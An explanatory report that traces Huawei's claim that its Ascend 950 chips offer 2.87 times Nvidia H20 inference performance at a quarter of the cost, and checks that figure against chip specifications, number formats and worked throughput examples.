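# Huawei's claim that the Ascend 950 beats Nvidia's H20 on speed and cost in South Korea

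## The Huawei and Nvidia chips and how their speed is measured

In July 2026, South Korean news outlets reported that Huawei, the Chinese electronics and telecommunications company, would start selling its Ascend 950 AI chips in South Korea in the fourth quarter. According to the reports, the chips have about 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20, a chip from the US company Nvidia, at about one quarter of the cost.

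The Ascend 950 and the H20 are accelerators, chips built to run the arithmetic of AI models. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and running it means doing many multiplications and additions with them. An accelerator does this quickly because it has many arithmetic units working in parallel and fast memory close by. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips, while Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs (neural processing units). Companies use both kinds for training, which sets a model's weights, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Huawei's claim in South Korea concerns inference.

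### Prefill and decode

Language model inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot generate them all at once.

The prefill stage depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic speed, which manufacturers give in TFLOPS (trillions of operations a second) or PFLOPS (thousands of trillions). The decode stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second.

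A rough calculation shows why. The H20 reads 4 terabytes (TB) a second and computes at 296 TFLOPS. If it runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, it has to read all 70 gigabytes (GB) of weights to write one token for one user, and that takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and the user gets at most 57 tokens a second, however fast those units are. When the chip reads a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it still needs 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the weights, but it uses each weight 4,000 times, and the arithmetic takes about 1.9 seconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed would nearly halve that time but would barely speed up decode.

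Operators can reduce decode's dependence on memory bandwidth by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once to produce a token for each of them. Engineers use the roofline model to find the point at which arithmetic replaces memory as the limit, dividing a chip's peak speed by its bandwidth. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates about 214 operations per byte for one version of Nvidia's H100, which has 835 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format and 3.9 TB/s. Memory limits any work that needs fewer operations per byte than that. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the chip would have to serve about 214 users at once before arithmetic became the limit. Even that estimate is optimistic, because each user's conversation has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip must read again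 for every new token and that users cannot share.

Nvidia's own products reflect the importance of bandwidth. The H200, which followed the H100, has the same arithmetic speed but larger and faster memory, with 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s instead of 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this change to the needs of decode. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US think tank Institute for Progress, also treats bandwidth as the usual bottleneck in inference. A single multiple for "inference performance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the stage of inference, the model and the number of users.

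### Number formats

Peak arithmetic speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, so arithmetic with fewer bits is less precise. It is also faster, because numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data traffic. On many recent chips, peak speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves. Huawei's planned figures for the Ascend 950, for example, were 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4.

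FP4 can represent only 16 values, which is too few for most models unless blocks of numbers share a scale factor. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes blocks of 64 numbers in Huawei's HiF4 format and 16 in Nvidia's NVFP4, while the MXFP4 format restricts the scale factor to powers of two. Huawei states the Ascend 950's FP4 speed in MXFP4. A buyer can use that speed only for models that still give good answers in that format, and only for the parts of the calculation that run in it.

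The H20 has no FP4 speed because it belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H100 and H200, and Hopper chips can't calculate in fewer than 8 bits. Khan and colleagues warn that comparisons between formats are not like for like. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), made the same objection to the 2.87 figure when Huawei introduced its new card, saying that nobody can verify an FP4 comparison with a chip that lacks FP4 arithmetic. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed roughly doubles the ratio through the choice of format alone.

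Hopper chips still get some benefit from 4-bit numbers. They can keep weights in memory as FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the calculation, which halves the data the chip has to read, as Khan and colleagues point out. The same method works for the KV cache. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that on an H200 a program reading a 4-bit cache ran 1.12 to 1.49 times as fast as the fastest 8-bit program at each problem size. The measurement covers one step of decode on a different Hopper chip, so it does not give a speed-up for a whole model on the H20, but it does mean that the lack of FP4 arithmetic slows a Hopper chip less in decode than in prefill.

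Sparsity can distort a comparison just as much. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four weights are zero, and Nvidia's data sheets often include the doubled speed. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the research firm TechInsights, lists the H200 at 3,958 TFLOPS and the H20 at 296, a ratio of 13, but only the H200 figure counts sparsity. With the 1,979 TFLOPS that Khan and colleagues use for Hopper chips in FP8, the ratio falls to 6.7. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives a ratio of a little over six.

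### The Ascend 950 chips and the systems that contain them

The Ascend 950 is a series of chips that the Huawei executive Eric Xu presented in September 2025. His keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), describes two chips that share the same processor silicon but have different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and for recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The Ascend 950DT is for decode and training. Both were to reach 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Xu announced 144 GB of memory at 4 TB/s for the 950DT. The 950PR was to have 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, according to *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), the research firm Forrester's summary of the event.

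Xu argued that the 950PR's slower memory saves customers money because prefill needs little bandwidth. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) gives another reason for the choice. Export controls leave Huawei short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most leading accelerators use, and Epoch AI thinks the company keeps its scarce supply for the 950DT. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory "HiBL 1.0" and classes it as HBM. Epoch AI believes it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. That evidence is thin, but the low bandwidth is Huawei's own specification. It is half that of the Ascend 910C, the company's leading chip of 2025.

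Huawei sells the 950PR on an accelerator card called the Atlas 350, which plugs into a server. The card debuted on 20 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). All of its main figures fall short of the roadmap. Tom's Hardware lists 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, up to 112 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s and a power rating of 600 watts, 200 more than the H20. The speed is lower because the Atlas 350 uses a version of the processor with 28 of the full 36 cores for matrix arithmetic, and 28/36 of 2 PFLOPS is 1.56. Chipmakers often sell such reduced versions so that they can use chips with a few defective cores.

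The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei's product pages now show it in complete systems, and some of its figures are also lower than on the roadmap. For the Atlas 650E, a server with eight of the chips, Huawei lists 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4, or 1.56 per chip, and 96 GB of memory per chip. The bandwidth is 4 TB/s, as Xu had announced. Huawei's technical documentation also includes a version of the chip with the full 144 GB.

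The largest of these systems is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many 950DT chips to work as one computer. Xu announced a maximum of 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, covering 1,000 square metres. Huawei's product page lists smaller versions with 64 or 1,024 chips. A 64-chip cabinet reaches 114.1 PFLOPS in FP4, or 1.78 PFLOPS per chip, and draws about 100 kilowatts. Huawei introduced the SuperPoD to customers outside China at a trade fair in Barcelona, according to its press release of 1 March (Huawei, 2026).

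A buyer can learn little about a single chip from figures for a whole SuperPoD. Xu compared the 8,192-chip version with the NVL144, a system that Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026, and claimed that Huawei's system would have 6.7 times the computing power. It would also have 56.8 times as many processors, so by Xu's numbers each Nvidia processor would be more than eight times as fast as each Huawei one.

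### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2025). In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by reworking the H100 into the H20 for Chinese customers, according to Mobile World Live. Sales began in early 2024, at first in what Tom's Hardware called "small batches".

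The rules at that time restricted arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to 296 TFLOPS in FP8, about 15% of the H100's. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, an entry in a public benchmark database lists 78 active processor cores, compared with 132 in the H100. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's, with 96 GB at 4 TB/s compared with 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s.

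As a result, the H20 is poor at training and good at decode. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, examined the specifications before mass production began and judged the H20 over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, also gives 20% and argues that the controls did not account for the growing importance of inference. This speed advantage is close to the H20's 19% lead in bandwidth, which suggests that the advantage applies to decode. In prefill, where arithmetic speed matters, the H20 should be far slower than the H100.

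Washington closed the gap in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth, according to a company securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to its results for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). The government later approved limited sales. According to McGuire, the H20 remained the best Nvidia chip that the United States allowed China to buy until it cleared the H200 in December 2025. A Chinese competitor selling at home would therefore naturally compare its own chips with the H20.

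The table compares the chips without sparsity. For the 950DT as listed, the ranges run from the Atlas 650E server's per-chip figure to the SuperPoD's, each calculated by dividing the system's total by its number of chips.

| | 950PR, 2025 roadmap | Atlas 350 (one 950PR), as sold | 950DT, 2025 roadmap | 950DT, as listed in systems | H20, as sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 1.56–1.78 PFLOPS | No FP4 arithmetic |
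| Peak speed, FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 0.80–0.92 PFLOPS | 0.296 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed, FP16 | Not given | 0.425 PFLOPS | Not given | 0.425–0.486 PFLOPS | 0.148 PFLOPS |
| Memory size | 128 GB | Up to 112 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Release | Planned for first quarter of 2026 | 20 March 2026 | Planned for fourth quarter of 2026 | Not given | Early 2024 |
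| Source | Xu; Forrester | Tom's Hardware; TrendForce; Huawei's card specification | Xu | Huawei (server); Huawei (SuperPoD) | TechInsights; Tom's Hardware; Wccftech |

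## Tracing who made the claim and how its wording changed

Huawei gave the performance figure, 2.87 times the H20, when it launched the Atlas 350 in March 2026. TrendForce's and Tom's Hardware's coverage of that launch does not include the cost figure, which appears in July in reports based on unnamed people in the South Korean industry.

### The July reports

On 1 July 2026, the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews published *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026), which cited industry sources in reporting that Huawei's Korean subsidiary was preparing to sell Ascend chips and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in the fourth quarter. Huawei Korea had signed its distributors but was still working out its prices. Searches in Korean did not find the newspaper's exact wording of the comparison with the H20, so the attribution of the two figures depends on English summaries.

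The fullest summary is TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips*, which was online by 2 July. According to TrendForce, ETNews reported that Huawei Korea would present the SuperPoD as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia, "claiming" that the 950PR has roughly 2.87 times the H20's inference performance at about one quarter of the cost. TrendForce thus attributes the claim to Huawei Korea secondhand, and no named person is given as the source of the pitch or the figures. TrendForce also cites Huawei Korea's chief executive, Valian Wang, who told Yonhap in late 2025 that the company would launch AI cards and data centre products in 2026. In TrendForce's account, Wang promised Korean companies an alternative to Nvidia but gave no figures for speed or price.

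On 6 July, Tom's Hardware's *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* attributed the comparison more firmly to Huawei. It credits ETNews with the story but introduces the comparison with "The company claims", as if Huawei were already telling customers what Huawei Korea was reportedly going to tell them. The article also says "Huawei concedes" that the 950PR trails the H200, whereas TrendForce had made that judgement without attributing it to Huawei. A concession from Huawei would be good evidence, since a company has little reason to understate its own product, but TrendForce's wording doesn't support one.

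Tom's Hardware also named a second distributor, Hansol PNS, which TrendForce had left out, so it probably didn't rely on TrendForce alone. Both give the same two figures, so ETNews probably printed them. This agreement doesn't make the figures more reliable, because both summaries go back to that one newspaper. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026), a DIGITIMES article of 3 July, likewise said Huawei was "reportedly" preparing the launch.

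ETNews published another article with a different price one minute after its main report. *통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략* (권, 2026) gave the journalist's own forecast that Huawei would advertise prices at half those of Nvidia's accelerators or less.

### The performance figure in March

The performance figure is better sourced. Huawei launched the Atlas 350 at a conference for its Chinese partners in Shenzhen, where Zhang Dixuan, the head of its Ascend computing business, spoke. TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, reported Zhang as saying that the card reaches 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, roughly 2.8 times the H20. Tom's Hardware gave the multiple as 2.87 and also attributed it to Huawei. The number in the July reports matches to two decimal places, so it almost certainly comes from this launch, whether or not anyone at Huawei Korea repeated it.

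Neither article gives test conditions, such as the model or the number of users. Searches found no Huawei press release with the figure, so Zhang may have given details that the coverage left out. But the coverage presents the multiple as a ratio of peak arithmetic speeds, which an engineer can calculate from two data sheets without running a model.

Even as a ratio of peak speeds, 2.87 doesn't match the 1.56 PFLOPS that the coverage reports beside it. The H20 has no FP4 arithmetic, and 1.56 PFLOPS is 5.3 times its FP8 speed, so Huawei must have obtained 2.87 from some other pair of numbers.

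One comparison from the launch was for a particular kind of work, multimodal generation, which means producing output such as images as well as text. According to the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, which TrendForce cites, the 950PR can be up to 60% faster than the H20 at this work, or 1.6 times its speed. The figure comes without test conditions, and TrendForce doesn't say where Mydrivers got it. Of the launch figures, it is the closest to what a buyer would understand by inference performance, and it is much lower than 2.87.

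| Date | Publication | Speaker | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post | Zhang Dixuan of Huawei | 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, roughly 2.8 times the H20 |
| March 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Huawei | FP4 speed 2.87 times the H20's |
| 1 July 2026 | 권, in ETNews | The journalist | Half the price of Nvidia's accelerators or less |
| By 2 July 2026 | TrendForce, citing ETNews | Huawei Korea, through unnamed sources | About 2.87 times the H20's inference performance at about one quarter of the cost |
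| 6 July 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing ETNews | "The company" | "Tripled" in the headline, about 2.87 times in the text, at around one quarter of the cost |

### From one card to a system of thousands

The most serious change was that the number described arithmetic speed in March but inference performance by July. Inference performance also depends on memory bandwidth, and the Atlas 350 has far less of it than the H20. Someone who read only the July reports would expect a model to answer 2.87 times as fast. Some of the launch coverage had already suggested this reading. Gizmochina, for example, listed "up to 2.8× performance boost" among its highlights, directly below the statement that the card was for inference.

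The rounding to three also began at the launch, with DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*. In July, the Tom's Hardware headline put "tripled inference performance" in quotation marks, although the article gives 2.87 and never uses the phrase. Rounding 2.87 to three adds less than 5%, so it matters little compared with the change from arithmetic to inference.

The July reports also applied a single-card figure to a very large system. TrendForce presents the SuperPoD as an alternative to Nvidia and supports this with a multiple for the 950PR. The Tom's Hardware headline combines clusters of 8,192 accelerators with the tripled performance. But the SuperPoD contains the 950DT, not the 950PR. The Atlas 350 does carry the 950PR, but its card-to-card connector links only two or four cards, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators.

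A multiple for the 950PR may not apply to the SuperPoD. The SuperPoD's 950DT chips read memory almost three times as fast as the Atlas 350, so they should do better in decode. But chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results, and they lose time waiting for one another. The SuperPoD's performance per chip could therefore be higher or lower than the Atlas 350's, depending on the model and how well the software divides the work, and only a test of the system could show which.

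Even the headline's figure of 8,192 chips is doubtful. ETNews wrote "up to" 8,192, as did Huawei's own roadmap. In September, 董 and 白 (2026) covered the launch of the next generation, the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua. They gave its maximum as 4,096 cards, up from 1,024 in the previous generation. The 1,024 figure matches the largest version on Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and is one eighth of the number in the headline.

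### One quarter, or half or less

The two prices that ETNews published on 1 July don't strictly contradict each other, since a quarter is also less than half, but a buyer would draw very different conclusions from them. If both referred to the H20 and the performance figure were right, the chip would give about 11.5 times the H20's performance for the same money at a quarter of the cost, and about 5.7 times at half the cost.

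But the two price comparisons probably don't refer to the same chips. 권 compared Huawei's prices with those of "Nvidia AI accelerators" in general and never mentioned the H20. Nvidia's leading chips cost far more than the H20, so half the price of one can equal the full price of an H20. If a leading chip cost $40,000 and an H20 cost $20,000, half the price of the first would be $20,000, while a quarter of the price of the second would be $5,000.

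The forecast also had a different basis. 권 reasoned from Huawei's entry into the South Korean market for mobile network equipment around 2013, when it undercut Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. The operator LG Uplus bought Huawei's equipment to reduce its total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus the cost of running the equipment over its life. 권 expected Huawei to price its AI chips low and again use total cost of ownership as the selling point. TrendForce's summary of the main article uses only the word "cost", which could mean the purchase price or the total cost of ownership.

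Tom's Hardware removed that ambiguity without explaining why. It reported that the 950PR costs about a quarter as much as the H20, then discussed the appeal of "a chip at one-quarter the price of the H20". It also mentioned Huawei's entry into the network equipment market in 2013 and the danger of becoming dependent on one supplier. Both points are in 권's article, so Tom's Hardware may well have used it, but it doesn't give the estimate of half or less.

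The claim of a quarter of the H20's cost should be read cautiously as a purchase price. Huawei Korea was still developing its prices on 1 July, so the figure can hardly come from a finished Korean price list. In March, Tom's Hardware had also passed on a Chinese price of 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, for the new Huawei product, within the range it gave for the H20, though it warned readers not to put much trust in such prices. That reported price is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the H20's, unless Huawei planned to sell far more cheaply in South Korea or the quarter referred to something other than the purchase price.

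### The H20 as Huawei's yardstick

Huawei had compared its products with the H20 before the Atlas 350 existed. In September 2025 Zhang Ping'an, the chief executive of its cloud business, presented CloudMatrix384, a system that customers use over the internet. Huawei Cloud's press release *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) states that CloudMatrix384's average inference performance per card was 3 to 4 times that of the H20. The average covered inference requests that need an answer at once (online), soon (nearline) or at any convenient time (offline).

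CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, the generation before the 950. Huawei Cloud attributed its performance to pooling the chips' computing power and memory and running tasks in parallel instead of one after another. The multiple per card therefore includes any gain from linking hundreds of cards. The multiple is explicitly about inference, unlike the figure from March 2026, but Huawei Cloud gave no model, number format or prompt length, and it didn't describe the H20 system used for comparison.

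Taken literally, the two claims would mean that the older chip beats the H20 by more than the newer one does. This could be true in decode, because the 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. More likely, Huawei measured a whole system's output per card in 2025 and one card's peak speed in 2026. Either way, the earlier claim doesn't confirm the later one.

The H20 was the natural chip to compare against in China in September 2025, but less so in March 2026, three months after the US had cleared the H200 for sale there. Comparing arithmetic speed with the H20 still favoured Huawei, because Nvidia had reduced that speed to comply with the export rules.

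Huawei has compared its whole systems with Nvidia's NVL144, a much more powerful system than the H20 chip. It claims 6.7 times the NVL144's computing power, a figure that Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) also reported. The figure appeared again in July 2026, when Huawei exhibited the SuperPoD at the World AI Conference. Sing Tao Daily's *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026) attributed it in the headline simply to the "Ascend 950". Within three weeks, readers could find the Ascend 950 described as both 2.87 times and 6.7 times as powerful as an Nvidia product, because the first figure is for a single chip and the second is for a system of thousands of chips.

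As in the NVL144 comparison, Huawei's older system, CloudMatrix384, relies on having more chips than its Nvidia rival. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that it outperforms Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures, using 384 chips against 72. Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* reports Huawei's view that only such large systems can overcome the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing.

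A one-to-one comparison with a stronger Nvidia chip would be more useful to a buyer outside China, and at least one Chinese company has published one. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026) includes a November commentary on Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker whose published benchmarks show its Tiangai 300 ahead of the H200 on selected measures. Both English accounts of the Korean plan place Huawei's 950PR behind the H200.

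## Checking the performance figure against the specifications

The launch coverage of the Atlas 350 gave the 2.87 multiple alongside an FP4 speed of 1.56 PFLOPS. If the multiple came from that speed, the H20 would have to run at about 0.54 PFLOPS (1.56 ÷ 2.87), but it has no such speed in any format. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists speeds for FP8, FP16 and TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), the highest being 0.296 PFLOPS in FP8. Counting sparsity would double that to 0.592 PFLOPS and give a ratio of 2.64.

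### Where the 2.87 probably comes from

Comparing both chips in FP16 does produce the multiple. The Atlas 350 reaches 425 TFLOPS in that format, according to Huawei specifications collected by Lockwood, which is 2.87 times the H20's 148 TFLOPS. Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E server lists the same per-chip speeds for FP4 and FP16.

| Formats compared | Atlas 350 (TFLOPS) | H20 (TFLOPS) | Ratio |
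|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 425 | 148 | 2.87 |
| TF32 on both | 212 | 74 | 2.86 |
| FP8 on both | 804 | 296 | 2.72 |
| FP4 against FP8 | 1,561 | 296 | 5.27 |
| FP4 against FP8 with sparsity | 1,561 | 592 | 2.64 |

The chips' published FP16 speeds are by far the most likely basis for the multiple, because their ratio matches it to two decimal places and needs no unusual assumptions. A test on a real model could also have given the same number. If the multiple does come from the FP16 speeds, it is a fair ratio, but the coverage attached it to the wrong speed figure.

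Even the FP16 ratio of 2.87 slightly overstates Huawei's lead. An accelerator has matrix units, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, and vector units for smaller steps. Lockwood notes that Huawei's speeds add the two together, whereas TweakTown gives the H20's speeds for its matrix units (Nvidia's "Tensor Cores") alone. Huawei's matrix units run FP8 at twice the FP16 rate and FP4 at four times, but the published speeds rise by less than that, from 425 TFLOPS in FP16 to 804 in FP8 and 1,561 in FP4. These figures fit if the vector units contribute a constant 46 TFLOPS and the matrix units contribute 379 TFLOPS in FP16. In that case, the Atlas 350's matrix units are 2.56 times as fast as the H20's in both FP16 and FP8. Counting the vector units on both chips would not bring the ratio back to 2.87, because the H20's are faster. Wccftech gives them 44 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, compared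 with 23 for the Atlas 350.

### What FP4 adds

If Huawei compared FP16 speeds, the objection by Tom's Hardware that nobody can verify the FP4 comparison applies only to how the coverage reported the figure. For a buyer who runs models in 8 bits, the relevant multiple is the FP8 ratio of about 2.7. It can rise towards 5.3, the ratio of the Ascend's FP4 speed to the H20's FP8 speed, only as far as the buyer's models tolerate 4-bit arithmetic. Most of the difficulty with 4 bits comes from activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from the user's text and multiplies by its weights. Engineers can choose scale factors to suit the weights, which they know in advance, but the activations change with every prompt.

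*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, separates the two effects. It compares three versions of a model with the same 4-bit weights in Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Using 4-bit activations lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points. Using 8-bit activations avoided this loss but gave up the faster arithmetic, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after Hopper) multiply in FP4 only when both weights and activations have 4 bits. The Ascend 950 probably also needs both to be 4-bit to reach its peak FP4 speed.

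Huawei's chip also uses MXFP4, which is usually less accurate than NVFP4. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), an 8-billion-weight Llama model with only its weights in 4 bits kept 98.1% of its average score under the best NVFP4 method and 96.8% under the best MXFP4 method. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports a larger average gap of 10% between the formats, which two additional techniques reduce to less than 1%. MXFP4's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the buyer's software includes such techniques.

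The largest losses occur in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Cruella* (2026) tested models with MXFP4 weights and found that moving attention to MXFP4 as well lowered scores by 15 to 65 points at a context of 16,000 tokens, and by 35 to 71 points at 32,000. With attention in 8 bits, the loss was at most 1.2 points. A sensible operator would therefore keep attention in at least 8 bits. If attention made up a fifth of the operations and the rest ran in FP4, the Atlas 350's average peak speed would be about 1.31 PFLOPS, or 4.4 times the H20's FP8 speed.

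The H20 can also run models with 4-bit weights, with little loss of accuracy. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes a way to run models with MXFP4 weights on 8-bit integer matrix units, which the H20 has. Rounding the activations to 8 bits raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.07 to 0.36.

### A 70-billion-weight model for one user

The Atlas 350 has 35% of the H20's memory bandwidth, and the faster 950PR listed in Huawei's specifications has 40%. The 950DT has the same bandwidth as the H20.

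A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, illustrates how these ratios affect an answer. With 70 billion weights and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, prefill takes 1.12 × 10¹⁵ operations, assuming two operations per weight per token, as *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) also does. The model would take up 140 GB in 16 bits, too much for a single H20 or Atlas 350. It needs 70 GB in 8 bits and 35 GB in FP4, a figure TrendForce also reported.

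| | H20 | Atlas 350 (950PR) | 950DT, as in the Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8-bit weights | 3.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Prefill, 4-bit weights | 3.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Decode ceiling, 8-bit weights | 57 tokens a second | 20 tokens a second | 57 tokens a second |
| Decode ceiling, 4-bit weights | 114 tokens a second | 40 tokens a second | 114 tokens a second |

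The 0.7-second figure assumes 4-bit activations throughout. All the values are limits set by arithmetic speed in prefill and by bandwidth in decode, and real systems do not reach them. In tests of single operations on one cluster of H20s, Liu measured 89% of the published FP8 speed and 81% of the published bandwidth. The prefill times also leave out the multiplications inside attention, which add about a tenth in Liu's example of a prompt this long.

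For a 500-token answer with 8-bit weights, the H20 needs at least 12.5 seconds and the Atlas 350 needs 26.4. The Atlas 350 produces its first token 2.4 seconds earlier but takes 32.5 milliseconds longer for each token after that, so the H20 catches up after about 74 tokens. With 4-bit weights and arithmetic, it catches up after about 190. For one person waiting for an answer of ordinary length, the Atlas 350 is slower than the H20, even though its arithmetic is nearly three times as fast.

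### Many users at once

A busy operator cares more about how many requests a chip can complete in an hour, and by that measure the Atlas 350 does much better. The number of users a chip can serve at once depends on how many KV caches fit in its memory. If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 eight-bit numbers per layer for each token, a common layout for models of this size, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB. With 70 GB of weights loaded, the H20 has room for 19 such conversations, and the Atlas 350, which has more memory, has room for 32.

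To generate one more token for each user, the chip must read the weights and all the caches, which takes about 24 milliseconds on the H20 and 80 on the Atlas 350. The H20 therefore generates about 800 tokens a second across all users and the Atlas 350 about 400, so the Atlas 350's larger memory makes up for only part of its lower bandwidth.

But each request also needs prefill, which takes up most of the H20's time when prompts are long. A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer occupies the H20 for 3.8 seconds of prefill and 0.6 seconds as its share of decode. The same request takes 1.4 and 1.2 seconds on the Atlas 350, which could therefore complete about 1.7 times as many requests in a day. Software that overlaps some users' prefill with other users' decode could raise that ratio, but not above 2.7, the ratio of the cards' arithmetic speeds. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit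 arithmetic throughout prefill, the Atlas 350 would complete 2.9 times as many requests, close to Huawei's figure, but the accuracy results for attention make those settings unrealistic.

The multiple depends on the mix of work. It shrinks as answers get longer, and the H20 matches the Atlas 350 at about 1,900 tokens. It also shrinks when prompts repeat earlier text. Programs that hold long conversations often resend the same text with a little added, and operators can keep the KV cache for that text instead of recomputing it. If only 1,000 of the 8,000 prompt tokens were new, the H20 would complete about 1.3 times as many 500-token answers as the Atlas 350.

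*Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) offers some independent support for Huawei's choice of more arithmetic and less bandwidth. It uses the ForeSight performance model to compare 180 hypothetical variants of the H20, each serving an 8-billion-weight model in 16 bits. The workload was 64 requests with prompts and answers of 2,048 tokens each. The variant with the best predicted performance for its cost had 104 processor cores instead of 78 and two thirds of the H20's bandwidth. Its predicted throughput was 1.33 times the H20's, but the lower bandwidth had already begun to limit performance at 104 cores, even though the variant still had about 2.7 TB/s, nearly twice as much as the Atlas 350.

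### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

Longer prompts require more arithmetic and more memory. At 32,000 tokens, each conversation in the example takes up 5.2 GB, so the H20 can hold only four and the Atlas 350 eight. Prefill takes four times as long on both chips, not counting the extra work of attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 500-token answer, the Atlas 350 still completes about 1.7 times as many requests as the H20, and the extra attention work would raise that somewhat. Xu made a related argument for the 950PR in his keynote, saying that AI agents keep lengthening the context and so need more computation before the first token. But 4-bit attention is least accurate on long prompts, so FP8 is the safer basis for comparing the chips on them.

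Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike dense models, divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Liu analyses one with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any token, running on 16 H20s. Each layer has 256 experts and uses eight for each token. With one user, the chips read few of the experts, but different users' tokens use different experts, so a batch of 64 tokens needs about 87% of them. The system then has to read nearly all the weights while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller model.

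This favours chips with higher bandwidth in decode. In Liu's example, with conversations of about 8,000 tokens, one common way of dividing the model fills the H20s' memory at about 70 users, well before arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Another layout spreads the KV caches across the chips and has room for about 644 users. Scaling Liu's estimates in proportion to the number of users suggests that arithmetic speed would become the limit at about 390 users in that layout. Only a very busy service would therefore benefit from faster arithmetic in decode.

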